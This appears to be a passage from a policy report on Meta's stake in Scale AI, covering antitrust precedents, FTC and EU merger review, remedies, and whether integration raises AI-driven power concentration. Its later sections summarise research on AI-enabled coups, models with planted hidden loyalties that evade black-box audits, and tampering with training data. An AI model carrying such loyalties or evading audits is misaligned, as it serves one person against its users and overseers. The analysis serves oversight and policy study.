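The first of the five was AT&T's purchase of Time Warner in 2018. AT&T owned the satellite service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned channels that competing services also carried. The Justice Department argued that AT&T could charge those competitors more for the channels, because some viewers would move to DirecTV if a competitor lost them. The foreclosure calculations above use the same reasoning. But the companies had promised to take price disputes to arbitration, and the judge accepted that this weakened the government's case. In 2019 an appeals court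 upheld his decision to allow the purchase.

The exception was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina makes the DNA-sequencing machines that Grail and its rivals needed for blood tests that look for many cancers at once. The FTC ordered Illumina to sell Grail in 2023. An appeals court found enough evidence of likely harm to competition but sent the case back because the FTC had applied the wrong standard to Illumina's offer to keep supplying Grail's rivals on equal terms. Illumina then gave up Grail. The government did well because the rivals had no good alternative to Illumina's machines, whereas Scale's customers could go to Surge, Mercor and others.

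Promises also helped the companies in other cases. Ferguson notes that the judge in the UnitedHealth case gave weight to an information barrier that the health insurer set up only after the government sued. Scale made similar promises in its June 2025 blog post, so Meta would start with some evidence in its favour.

Market share would be another problem for the government. According to the *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026), the 2023 guidelines presume harm if the merged firm controls at least 50% of what rivals need, and courts usually want at least 30–40%. Scale's 2024 revenue was about 35% of the combined revenue of the four vendors with published estimates for that year, a group that leaves out Appen, Mercor and many smaller firms. Scale's current sales of about $1 billion are 7–10% of the market, which Ansari estimates at $10–15 billion.

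A buyer can lose a case even if its purchase closes off a small share of demand. Meador cites the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling against Ford, whose purchase closed off only about 10% of the demand for spark plugs. But the market for replacement plugs was highly concentrated and hard to enter, while labelling is much easier to enter.

The government's case has also weakened with time. In June 2025 it could only have argued about what might happen, but it now has 18 months of evidence. Most of that evidence favours Meta, because Scale's former customers found other vendors without any published sign of delay.

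### A similar deal in quantum computing

The closest US case to Meta's involves quantum computers, machines that could solve some problems far faster than ordinary ones. In January 2026 IonQ, which develops them, agreed to buy SkyWater for $1.8 billion. SkyWater makes specialised chips for IonQ and several of its rivals. Like Scale's customers, the rivals feared slower service and an owner that could see their plans.

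The FTC's two commissioners disagreed. Ferguson thought IonQ could delay its rivals by withholding chips, and that switching suppliers could add "many months" to their projects. He considered the danger temporary, because the government was paying for new chip factories, and proposed conditions instead of a ban.

Meador saw too little evidence of harm. SkyWater had eight quantum customers at the end of 2025 and dozens of companies were working on quantum computing, so it was not a "must have" supplier. He also argued that IonQ had good reason to keep SkyWater neutral, since a factory that serves everyone is worth more. Scale's experience suggests some caution here, because customers may leave if they don't believe a supplier will stay neutral, even when its owner wants it to.

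The FTC's vote tied one to one. *The FTC's Decision To Close Its Investigation In IonQ/SkyWater*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, explains that a tie is not enough to bring a challenge, so the FTC let the deal close without conditions in July 2026. The commission normally has five members but had only two because President Trump had fired two Democrats and a third Republican had left, Semafor reported.

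The same two commissioners can agree on conditions when a supplier matters more. In October 2026 they proposed a settlement under which the FTC let the advertising group Publicis buy LiveRamp for about $2.2 billion, subject to rules on how Publicis behaves. LiveRamp is the leading US company for connecting advertisers' data and the only one offering the full range of such services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026).

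Meta's deal looks more like the SkyWater deal than the LiveRamp one. Switching suppliers is easier in labelling than in chipmaking, so Ferguson's reasoning would be weaker against Meta than it was against IonQ.

### The FTC and hire-and-invest deals

In January 2025, before Meta's deal with Scale, FTC staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to obtain the contracts. Staff found that the cloud companies had received financial stakes or shares of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developer did. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

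The report warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power and engineers. It reached no conclusion about whether any partnership was illegal.

Staff also worried that a cloud company could see sensitive technical information belonging to the partner it had invested in. Public Knowledge applies this concern to Meta's investment in Scale, but that situation differs because Scale's customers, who had no agreement with Meta, feared that Meta would learn about them.

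The FTC has looked into earlier hire-and-invest deals. It took no action over Amazon's hiring of the founders of Adept, an AI start-up. It also asked about Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but had not acted more than a year later, Godoy reported in June 2025. Microsoft had paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the policy institute American Action Forum. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, much as Scale seems to have done with Meta's money.

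The FTC took a firmer tone in 2026. In January Ferguson announced that it was "beginning to look very closely" at such deals and might issue guidance on when companies must file, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In February several senators wrote to both agencies, calling the deals "de facto mergers". Meador has expressed concern that a company might hire experts only to keep them from its rivals. MLex (2026) reported that by June Ferguson thought the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed, and was studying whether its existing powers were enough.

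None of this had led to a case by 26 November 2026, when Mayer Brown wrote that US authorities had not yet taken action over hiring deals. In mid-2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and the twelve groups called for scrutiny of Meta's investment. The groups also linked the investment to the FTC's lawsuit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta won in November 2025.

Labelling does not seem to be a priority for the Federal Trade Commission. In August 2026 its chairman, Ferguson, described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and placed the main risks in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He also worried about companies buying control of a chokepoint. His ranking matches the evidence on which inputs are hard to replace.

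The FTC is also struggling to extend its filing rules. In 2024 it required companies to give more information about a merger, but a federal judge struck down the change. The government's appeal is on hold until the end of December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Meta did not have to submit a form, so the change would not have affected it.

### Microsoft and Inflection in Europe

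European authorities went further than the FTC on Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The UK, Germany and the European Commission all concluded that hiring a company's team and licensing its technology can amount to a merger, but none of them blocked the deal.

| Authority | Result for Microsoft and Inflection | Could it review a 49% non-voting stake? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Cleared, September 2024 | Yes, if the investor gains "material influence" |
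| German Federal Cartel Office | No power to act, November 2024 | Yes, if the company does enough business in Germany |
| European Commission | No decision, September 2024 | Only if the investor gains control |

The UK authority found that Inflection's staff and know-how, together with the licence, were a business that Microsoft had taken over. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. The authority could have asked whether Meta had material influence over Scale through its investment, its orders and Wang's place on the board. It has been cautious about finding such influence. In November 2024 it decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, although Google held non-voting shares in the company and sold it computing power. The authority normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, so its chance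 to review Meta's investment probably ended in October 2025.

Germany dropped the Inflection case because the company had hardly any business there. German law reaches further than the others in that it treats buying 25% of a company's capital as a merger, even if the shares carry no votes. Meta's 49% stake in Scale would therefore count, but Meta would have had to notify the German competition authority only if Scale had substantial operations in Germany. There is no public record of a German review.

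The Inflection deal fell below the EU's revenue thresholds, so the European Commission tried to take it up at the request of several member states. In September 2024, the EU's top court ruled in Illumina and Grail that the Commission cannot accept a case from a country that has no power to review the deal itself. The countries then withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter. According to Torys, it now encourages countries that can review hiring deals to refer them.

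### New merger guidelines in Brussels

The Commission is also changing how it judges mergers. In April 2026 it published draft guidelines to replace its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and its 2008 guidelines on vertical and other mergers. The law firm Weil (2026) expected few changes before the final version and thought the Commission would start applying the new approach immediately. Late in 2026, The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reported that the Commission would adopt the guidelines within days.

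Several parts of the EU's new merger guidelines are relevant to a deal like Meta's. *Risks to innovation, data-sharing and labor detailed in EU’s new M&A guidelines* (Crofts and Hirst, 2026), published before the guidelines, reported that they were due to cover minority shareholdings and the risk that a merged company will see its rivals' sensitive data. Chambers (2026), a legal publisher, reports that the draft also covers deals that worsen rivals' access to future innovation or important data. The draft treats "entrenchment" as a harm too, meaning that a dominant company buys something that makes its position harder to attack.

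The EU's General Court accepted the entrenchment argument in September 2026. It upheld the Commission's ban on the hotel site Booking buying the flight agency eTraveli, even though the purchase would have added less than 1% to Booking's share of its main market, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). Entrenchment would be hard to argue in the case of Meta's investment in Scale, because Meta was behind in AI at the time. The argument would fit Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face better, because Nvidia already leads in AI chips.

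The guidelines also give companies more room to argue that a merger will increase investment or help Europe compete with the United States and China, which may make some deals easier to approve. They do not give the Commission power over more deals, and a lack of power was its problem with Inflection. Under EU merger law, the Commission can still review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control, and Meta's shares alone do not bring one.

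### Which remedies would have made a difference?

Ferguson's proposed order for SkyWater is a good guide to the conditions a US agency might have put on Meta. It would have required separate teams for IonQ and its rivals, equal access to chips, help for customers who wanted to leave, fast arbitration of disputes and an outside monitor. It would also have protected whistleblowers and made IonQ tell the FTC before buying another chip factory.

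Separate teams and strict limits on information would have most directly addressed Google's fears. Scale promised much of this anyway, and two people told Godoy that Wang would have had restricted access to information as a director. An order requiring these measures would have added a monitor with the right to check compliance, and penalties for violations. It could not have removed what Wang already knew, and it would probably have come too late, because Google began leaving within days, while the FTC took six months to finish its review of SkyWater.

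A duty to supply would have changed little, because Scale did not refuse anyone and its customers left by choice. Equal-access rules might have stopped Meta from getting scarce experts before other customers, if the reported "priority access" exists. Help with switching would have been useful to customers in the middle of a project, but Google's contracts already let it leave quickly.

Supply duties would be much more useful for compute than for data labelling. SpaceX can end Reflection AI's contract with 90 days' notice, and Reflection might need longer than that to find another cluster. A competition authority could require SpaceX to give a year's notice, or equal access to new chips.

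Authorities can sometimes order a company to give rivals access even without a merger. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta abused a dominant position, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). The Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share, so it could not easily use this power against a labelling company.

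Limits on shared directors would have imposed little burden and been fairly effective. Wang could have left Scale's board when he joined Meta, which would have closed the most obvious channel between the companies and let someone independent lead the choice of Scale's next chief executive. If Wang votes Meta's shares, he would also have had to hand those votes to an independent trustee, because otherwise he could still have helped choose the board's members after leaving it. Neither step would have reduced Meta's leverage as a large customer.

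Divestiture means making Meta sell its shares. It would remove Meta's claim on Scale's profits and give customers a neutral supplier again, but it would not undo the hiring, since a court would not order Wang to return to Scale. It would also be slow. The Supreme Court ordered du Pont to give up its GM shares in 1961, twelve years after the government sued. If Scale is worth only its pre-deal value of $13.8 billion, Meta's 49% stake would sell for about $6.8 billion, less than half of what Meta paid. The threat of such a loss might deter the next buyer. Divestiture would do little for Google, though, because it has already found other vendors.

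Advance notice might have made the most difference. If Meta had been required to file, the FTC could have negotiated conditions while Scale was still neutral and its customers were still deciding what to do. Congress could extend the filing duty to large non-voting stakes, for example those above 25% of a company's capital, as in Germany. An agency can also ask a court to require notice from a single company, as the Justice Department did in 2025 when it sought advance notice of Google's AI investments in its online search case. The drawback of requiring notice is that authorities would have to read filings from many harmless investments.

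A stricter idea is to forbid companies that rent out computing power from developing AI models. In 1906 the US Congress did something similar to railways, barring them from carrying most goods they produced themselves so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. Such a rule would have had little effect on Meta's deal, because Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own products and Scale does not sell computing power.

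Requiring companies to separate their cloud businesses from AI model development would affect Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Google would have to separate its cloud business from Gemini, and SpaceX would have to choose between developing Grok and renting out computing power. Anthropic would no longer rent chips from companies that compete with it, but it might have less money and computing power, because its suppliers have also been its investors. SpaceX might also decide to keep all of Colossus for Grok, which would leave other developers with fewer places to rent chips. A duty to treat tenants equally would carry less of that risk, though someone would have to check that the owner was obeying it.

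## Does owning both make a dangerous concentration of power more likely?

Owning both compute and a labelling company probably makes a dangerous concentration of power slightly more likely, and compute accounts for most of the increase. An independent labelling vendor is a weak check on a developer, because its staff see only part of the work and the developer can replace it within months. The larger dangers are that a few people get sole access to the most capable models, and that AI replaces the people who build those models. Either can happen without the developer buying a supplier.

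### Market power and unchecked power

A company with market power can raise its prices or worsen its service without losing many customers. Courts, regulators, lawmakers and rivals can still restrain it. The larger worry is that a small group could gain economic, political or military power that nobody else can check.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, defines the risk to include AI-driven concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful systems, when it makes society less equal. In one example, people hand more and more decisions to AI tools from two companies, and the owners' influence grows without anyone seizing power.

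A large market share doesn't by itself lead to unchecked power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Those means still work to some degree on Meta. When it shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, the European Commission ordered it to let them back in. A company whose leaders could safely ignore such an order would be a much more serious problem.

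### How could a few people use AI to seize power?

The fullest argument that this could happen is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to turn up, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do all these jobs would remove that limit. The report identifies three risk factors.

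- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey one person. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A model appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. The head of an AI company could order obedient AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation could pass it on to later ones, until an army or government adopted one of them.
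- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could use it to break into an army's automated weapons, or to build weapons of their own in secret.

Each factor makes the others worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers, for example, could create hidden loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find.

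The argument depends on AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, when the report appeared. The first two factors also require governments or armies to rely on that AI. More than a year later, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might gain them soon. Forethought accepts that secretly planting a loyalty in a well-known model would be very difficult today because it would take people a lot of technical work, but it worries that AI will take over that work.

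Company leaders are a particular concern in both reports. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with a model and rate insiders as moderately likely. But they point out that a chief executive can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A junior engineer trying this would have to get past a manager.

Testing the finished model may not be enough to catch a hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box tests mostly missed one in small models, while checks of the training data could find it. People who see training data could therefore be a valuable check, which is the best reason to care who employs them.

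### From market leader to political power

A company could also gain political power gradually and legally. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power. The firm can afford to lobby, and it has high profits to protect. If lobbying succeeds, the new rules protect its market position and it has more money to lobby again.

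*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company might make a temporary lead in AI permanent. The company could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape national and international regulation while it has the influence to do so. Forethought adds that the company could buy up chips and lobby for restrictions on competitors.

A supplier can gain power from its customers' dependence, even without lobbying. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* uses the term "private governance" for company decisions that work like public rules, such as a cloud provider's terms on what research its customers may do. According to the paper, the danger is greatest when people need the service, they can't easily replace the provider, the provider makes decisions in secret, and nobody can effectively appeal. Labelling vendors are easy to replace, so they don't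 meet the second condition, but a company that controls scarce compute could meet all four.

The gradual route needs less capable technology than a coup and is harder to recognise, since lobbying and patents are ordinary business. It also gives voters, courts and competitors more time to respond. Those outside checks matter more at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg can outvote the other shareholders.

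### The case against integration

The argument that vertical integration makes abuse easier has three premises:

1. Outside suppliers can refuse to help with harmful work, notice it or report it.
2. Integration removes those suppliers.
3. Fewer people then have to agree before a developer's leaders can misuse its models.

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a blog post by the research group AI Impacts, makes a closely related argument. It imagines an industry in which separate companies make the chips, make the operating systems, collect the training data, train the base models and fine-tune them. The staff of any one company could slow the whole industry if they became alarmed, but if a single company did all five jobs, the industry would depend on that company's caution alone.

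Forethought also recommends encouraging "vertical disintegration" by supporting firms that specialise in fine-tuning, in the software around a model, or in selling access to it, and by discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. On that view, Google's chip programme is a greater concern than Meta's stake in Scale AI.

### Would a labelling vendor refuse?

At least one labelling company has refused to keep working for a leading developer. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama, which employed labellers in Kenya, had ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, about eight months early. OpenAI had ordered violent and sexual images, and some of the images Sama gathered were illegal in the United States. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had not wanted the illegal ones. Sama's withdrawal had no visible effect on OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November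 2022.

A vendor's refusal has so little effect because other vendors want the work. AI Impacts assumes only one company at each stage, so nobody can turn to a competitor, but in labelling a developer can leave a vendor that objects to an order as easily as Google left Scale. The competition that protects rival developers from a vendor's owner therefore also makes it hard for a vendor to stop a developer from doing something dangerous.

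Suppliers could refuse more effectively by acting together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes independent organisations that bargain with AI companies on behalf of the people whose information the companies need. Continuing negotiation would make developers somewhat accountable to them. A similar organisation for specialist labellers might work in a field with few experts, such as advanced chemistry, but would be much weaker in programming, where a developer can use its own engineers.

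### What can labellers see and report?

Labellers see only their own tasks and often don't know which developer ordered them. Someone who writes training problems about payments learns what the model should do when two customers pay at once, but not who will use the model. Labellers could notice an instruction to reward answers that flatter a particular politician, but a company head who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would have little reason to send that work to strangers when a trusted employee or an AI system could do it.

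Confidentiality agreements discourage labellers from reporting what they do see. In the United States, such an agreement generally can't stop a worker from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. But a contractor may not know that, may not be sure that what they saw was a crime, and can lose the work without notice or explanation.

Some labellers have spoken out anyway. Sama's workers told TIME that they were paid less than $2 an hour and read descriptions of abuse all day. Most of what labellers have made public concerns pay, conditions and disturbing material. No labeller is widely known to have exposed a developer's plan to misuse a model, although there may have been no such plan to expose.

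### Do cloud companies see more?

A cloud company knows how much computing a developer uses, when, and who pays, so it could notice a large unannounced training run. It normally promises not to look at customers' data, so it wouldn't know what the model was learning.

A cloud supplier can withdraw services from a customer, as Microsoft did in 2025. The Guardian reported in August that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and cut off some of the unit's services in September. It acted only after journalists had reported the problem, and the unit had already moved the data out, according to the Guardian.

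| Outsider | What it can see | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling vendor | The tasks it writes or checks | The developer orders elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Amount, timing and payment | A long delay if compute is scarce |
| Chip supplier | Size of orders | New orders stop, but delivered chips keep working |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer allows | The developer can often release the model anyway |

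A developer that rents data centres can't easily hide the size of its training runs from their owner. Removing this check is the clearest way that owning compute makes a developer less accountable. But the owner may not use its power well, because SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have commercial interests in the developers they supply. SpaceX, for example, would lose billions of dollars in rent if it refused Anthropic.

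### Does integration remove outsiders?

Meta's purchase removed few outsiders from its pipeline. Meta's core lab kept ordering from Surge and Mercor, and when Meta later moved work away from vendors, it gave the work to its own engineers.

Those engineers may be better placed to notice something wrong than outside labellers were, because they know who their customer is, can ask colleagues what a task is for, and understand how the model will use it. Some have already spoken out, though mainly about their own treatment. But Meta employs them, so speaking out could end their careers, not just one contract.

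A developer can also create some separation inside the company. Forethought suggests using separate teams to write the rules for a model's behaviour, write the software that turns those rules into data, produce the data, and train the model. Someone on one team would then find it much harder to plant a loyalty in the model than someone who could influence every stage. This protects better against a rogue engineer than against the chief executive, because all the teams answer to the chief executive.

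Keeping the stages in separate companies can blur responsibility. Hopkins and colleagues connect AI supply chains with the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a harmful result that each can blame the others. If a model behaves badly, the developer can point to the vendor's tasks and the vendor can point to the developer's instructions. An integrated developer has nobody else to blame, but it can also keep the problem quiet more easily.

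### How many people would need to agree?

Suppose that 50 employees would know about a plan to misuse a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If 100 outside labellers are also involved, but see so little that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the total rises to 93%. Removing the labellers therefore barely changes the chance that someone reports the plan.

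The labellers matter more if AI has replaced most of the employees. With only five employees in the plan, the chance of a report is 23%, and 100 labellers would raise it to 30%. The percentages are invented, and in reality one resignation may encourage others. But the example shows that the number of informed employees matters more than the labellers. Cutting that number from 50 to five lowers the chance of a report by about 70 percentage points, ten times as much as removing the labellers does in the smaller company.

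By then, though, the labellers would probably be gone too, because AI able to do the work of 45 researchers could probably also grade answers and write practice tasks. So the people outside the company would probably no longer be involved when they would be most useful.

### Several rivals and shared suppliers

Competition between developers may be a better safeguard than separating developers from their suppliers. Forethought argues that several projects with similar abilities could monitor each other's systems, and that one company's hidden loyalties would then do less damage. If one project were far ahead, no outsider would be skilled enough to check its models. Several integrated companies could therefore be safer than one developer that dominated the market and bought everything from independent suppliers.

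Competition prevents a dangerous concentration of power only if the rivals are independent and nearly equal. A government might buy automated weapons from three manufacturers and still be exposed to a single AI company if all three used its AI to design them. Forethought also warns that leaders of one company could seize power even when several others have similar models. AI Impacts stresses that developers who believe they are in a race may take less care.

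Independent vendors create a different kind of shared weakness, as the Mercor breach showed. Someone who tampered with a shared vendor's data might affect several models, although each developer would mix the data with its own and check it separately. Banerjee and Aarne note that most post-training data comes from private sources, so anyone tampering with it needs inside access, and they suspect that developers examine it less carefully than material from the public web. A labelling vendor is one of the few outside companies with such access. Moving labelling in-house removes the vendor's access but does not reduce that of the developer's own executives.

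### Compute, weights and automated research

Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink for three reasons: training is becoming more expensive, AI that does AI research could let one company pull ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. The supply of labelled data is not one of its reasons. Compute directly affects the first two, because training and automated researchers both need chips. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

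Whoever controls a model's weights can run it without the restrictions that apply to the public version. Owning a labelling company doesn't give a developer the weights of other developers' models or the compute to run them. Meta already had the weights and compute to run its own models before it invested in Scale.

Developers also decide who may use their most dangerous capabilities. Glasswing, for example, gives a small coalition of organisations access to capabilities the public doesn't get. *The coup that arrived early*, a forum post, counts this as exclusive access in practice, even if everyone involved means well. That seems too harsh, because Forethought recommends giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and sharing with several partners is much safer than keeping the tools for one executive. The post is right, though, that choosing the partners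 gives a private company a good deal of power. The company has this power whether or not it owns the labelling vendor.

### Replacing labellers with AI

A developer can remove human labellers from its pipeline without an acquisition, by using AI to grade answers and generate tasks. This requires no seller's consent or merger notification. There is no obvious objection under competition law, because replacing a supplier with software is normally legal and often cheaper.

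The change is only partial so far, since people still write many of the tasks and grading rules. These people may also learn more about the developer's aims than earlier labellers did, because writing the rules for grading a million answers shows them what the developer wants the model to become, not just which of two answers is better. But the company can choose these few people carefully, and would probably prefer trusted employees for its most sensitive work.

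AI systems could provide a check if developers trained them to. Forethought wants models to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around a company's security, and to alert independent people outside the company when someone asks for help with a coup. An AI grader with those rules might be harder to intimidate than a contractor. But the developer trains the grader, and an executive who wants a hidden loyalty may be able to order a version without the rules, so someone outside the company has to be able to verify which version it is using.

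### Safeguards in late 2026

The most useful safeguards would replace suppliers' weak and accidental oversight with oversight by people whose job it is. Most of the safeguards below exist in some form in late 2026, but few give outsiders a right to see how a developer trains its models.

Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code and development records. An evaluator who works inside the developer for months could examine these much better than one who tests a finished model for a week. So far, developers have let outside testers in mostly by choice, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods for finding hidden loyalties, in both data and finished models, seriously underdeveloped. They want US intelligence agencies to test developers' security by trying to break in, and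 private firms to test whether the models can be corrupted.

**Disclosure of training data.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Meta's summary names no data vendors. With a list of vendors, regulators would know whom to question, but the list would not reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. To find one, an auditor needs the data itself, which developers could share in confidence.

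**Compute reporting.** Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations. The United States had a similar rule with a threshold ten times higher, under an order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. These notices tell regulators that a large model exists, which partly replaces what an outside cloud provider would have known. Forethought would also have developers report what they use their compute for. Those reports could show that a large share was reserved for one executive's private projects, a warning sign that a training total can't show.

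California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report serious dangers from AI. Its special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, which excludes most contract labellers. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. For labellers, this difference matters more than whether a developer owns their vendor.

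Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that fear of misuse is leaving a handful of companies to decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, though he doesn't want developers to release everything. The nearest American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, partly with computing time that companies donate. California's law also created a group to design a public cluster called CalCompute, and the group's report is due by 1 January 2027.

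Neither project has funding close to the tens of billions of dollars that a leading developer spends in a year, so public compute is unlikely to produce a rival to the largest companies soon. Giving public researchers enough capacity to test developers' claims is a more realistic aim, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that they need it to avoid depending on the firms they are evaluating. Finding a hidden loyalty in a developer's model takes far less compute than training a competing model, provided the developer is required to hand the model over.
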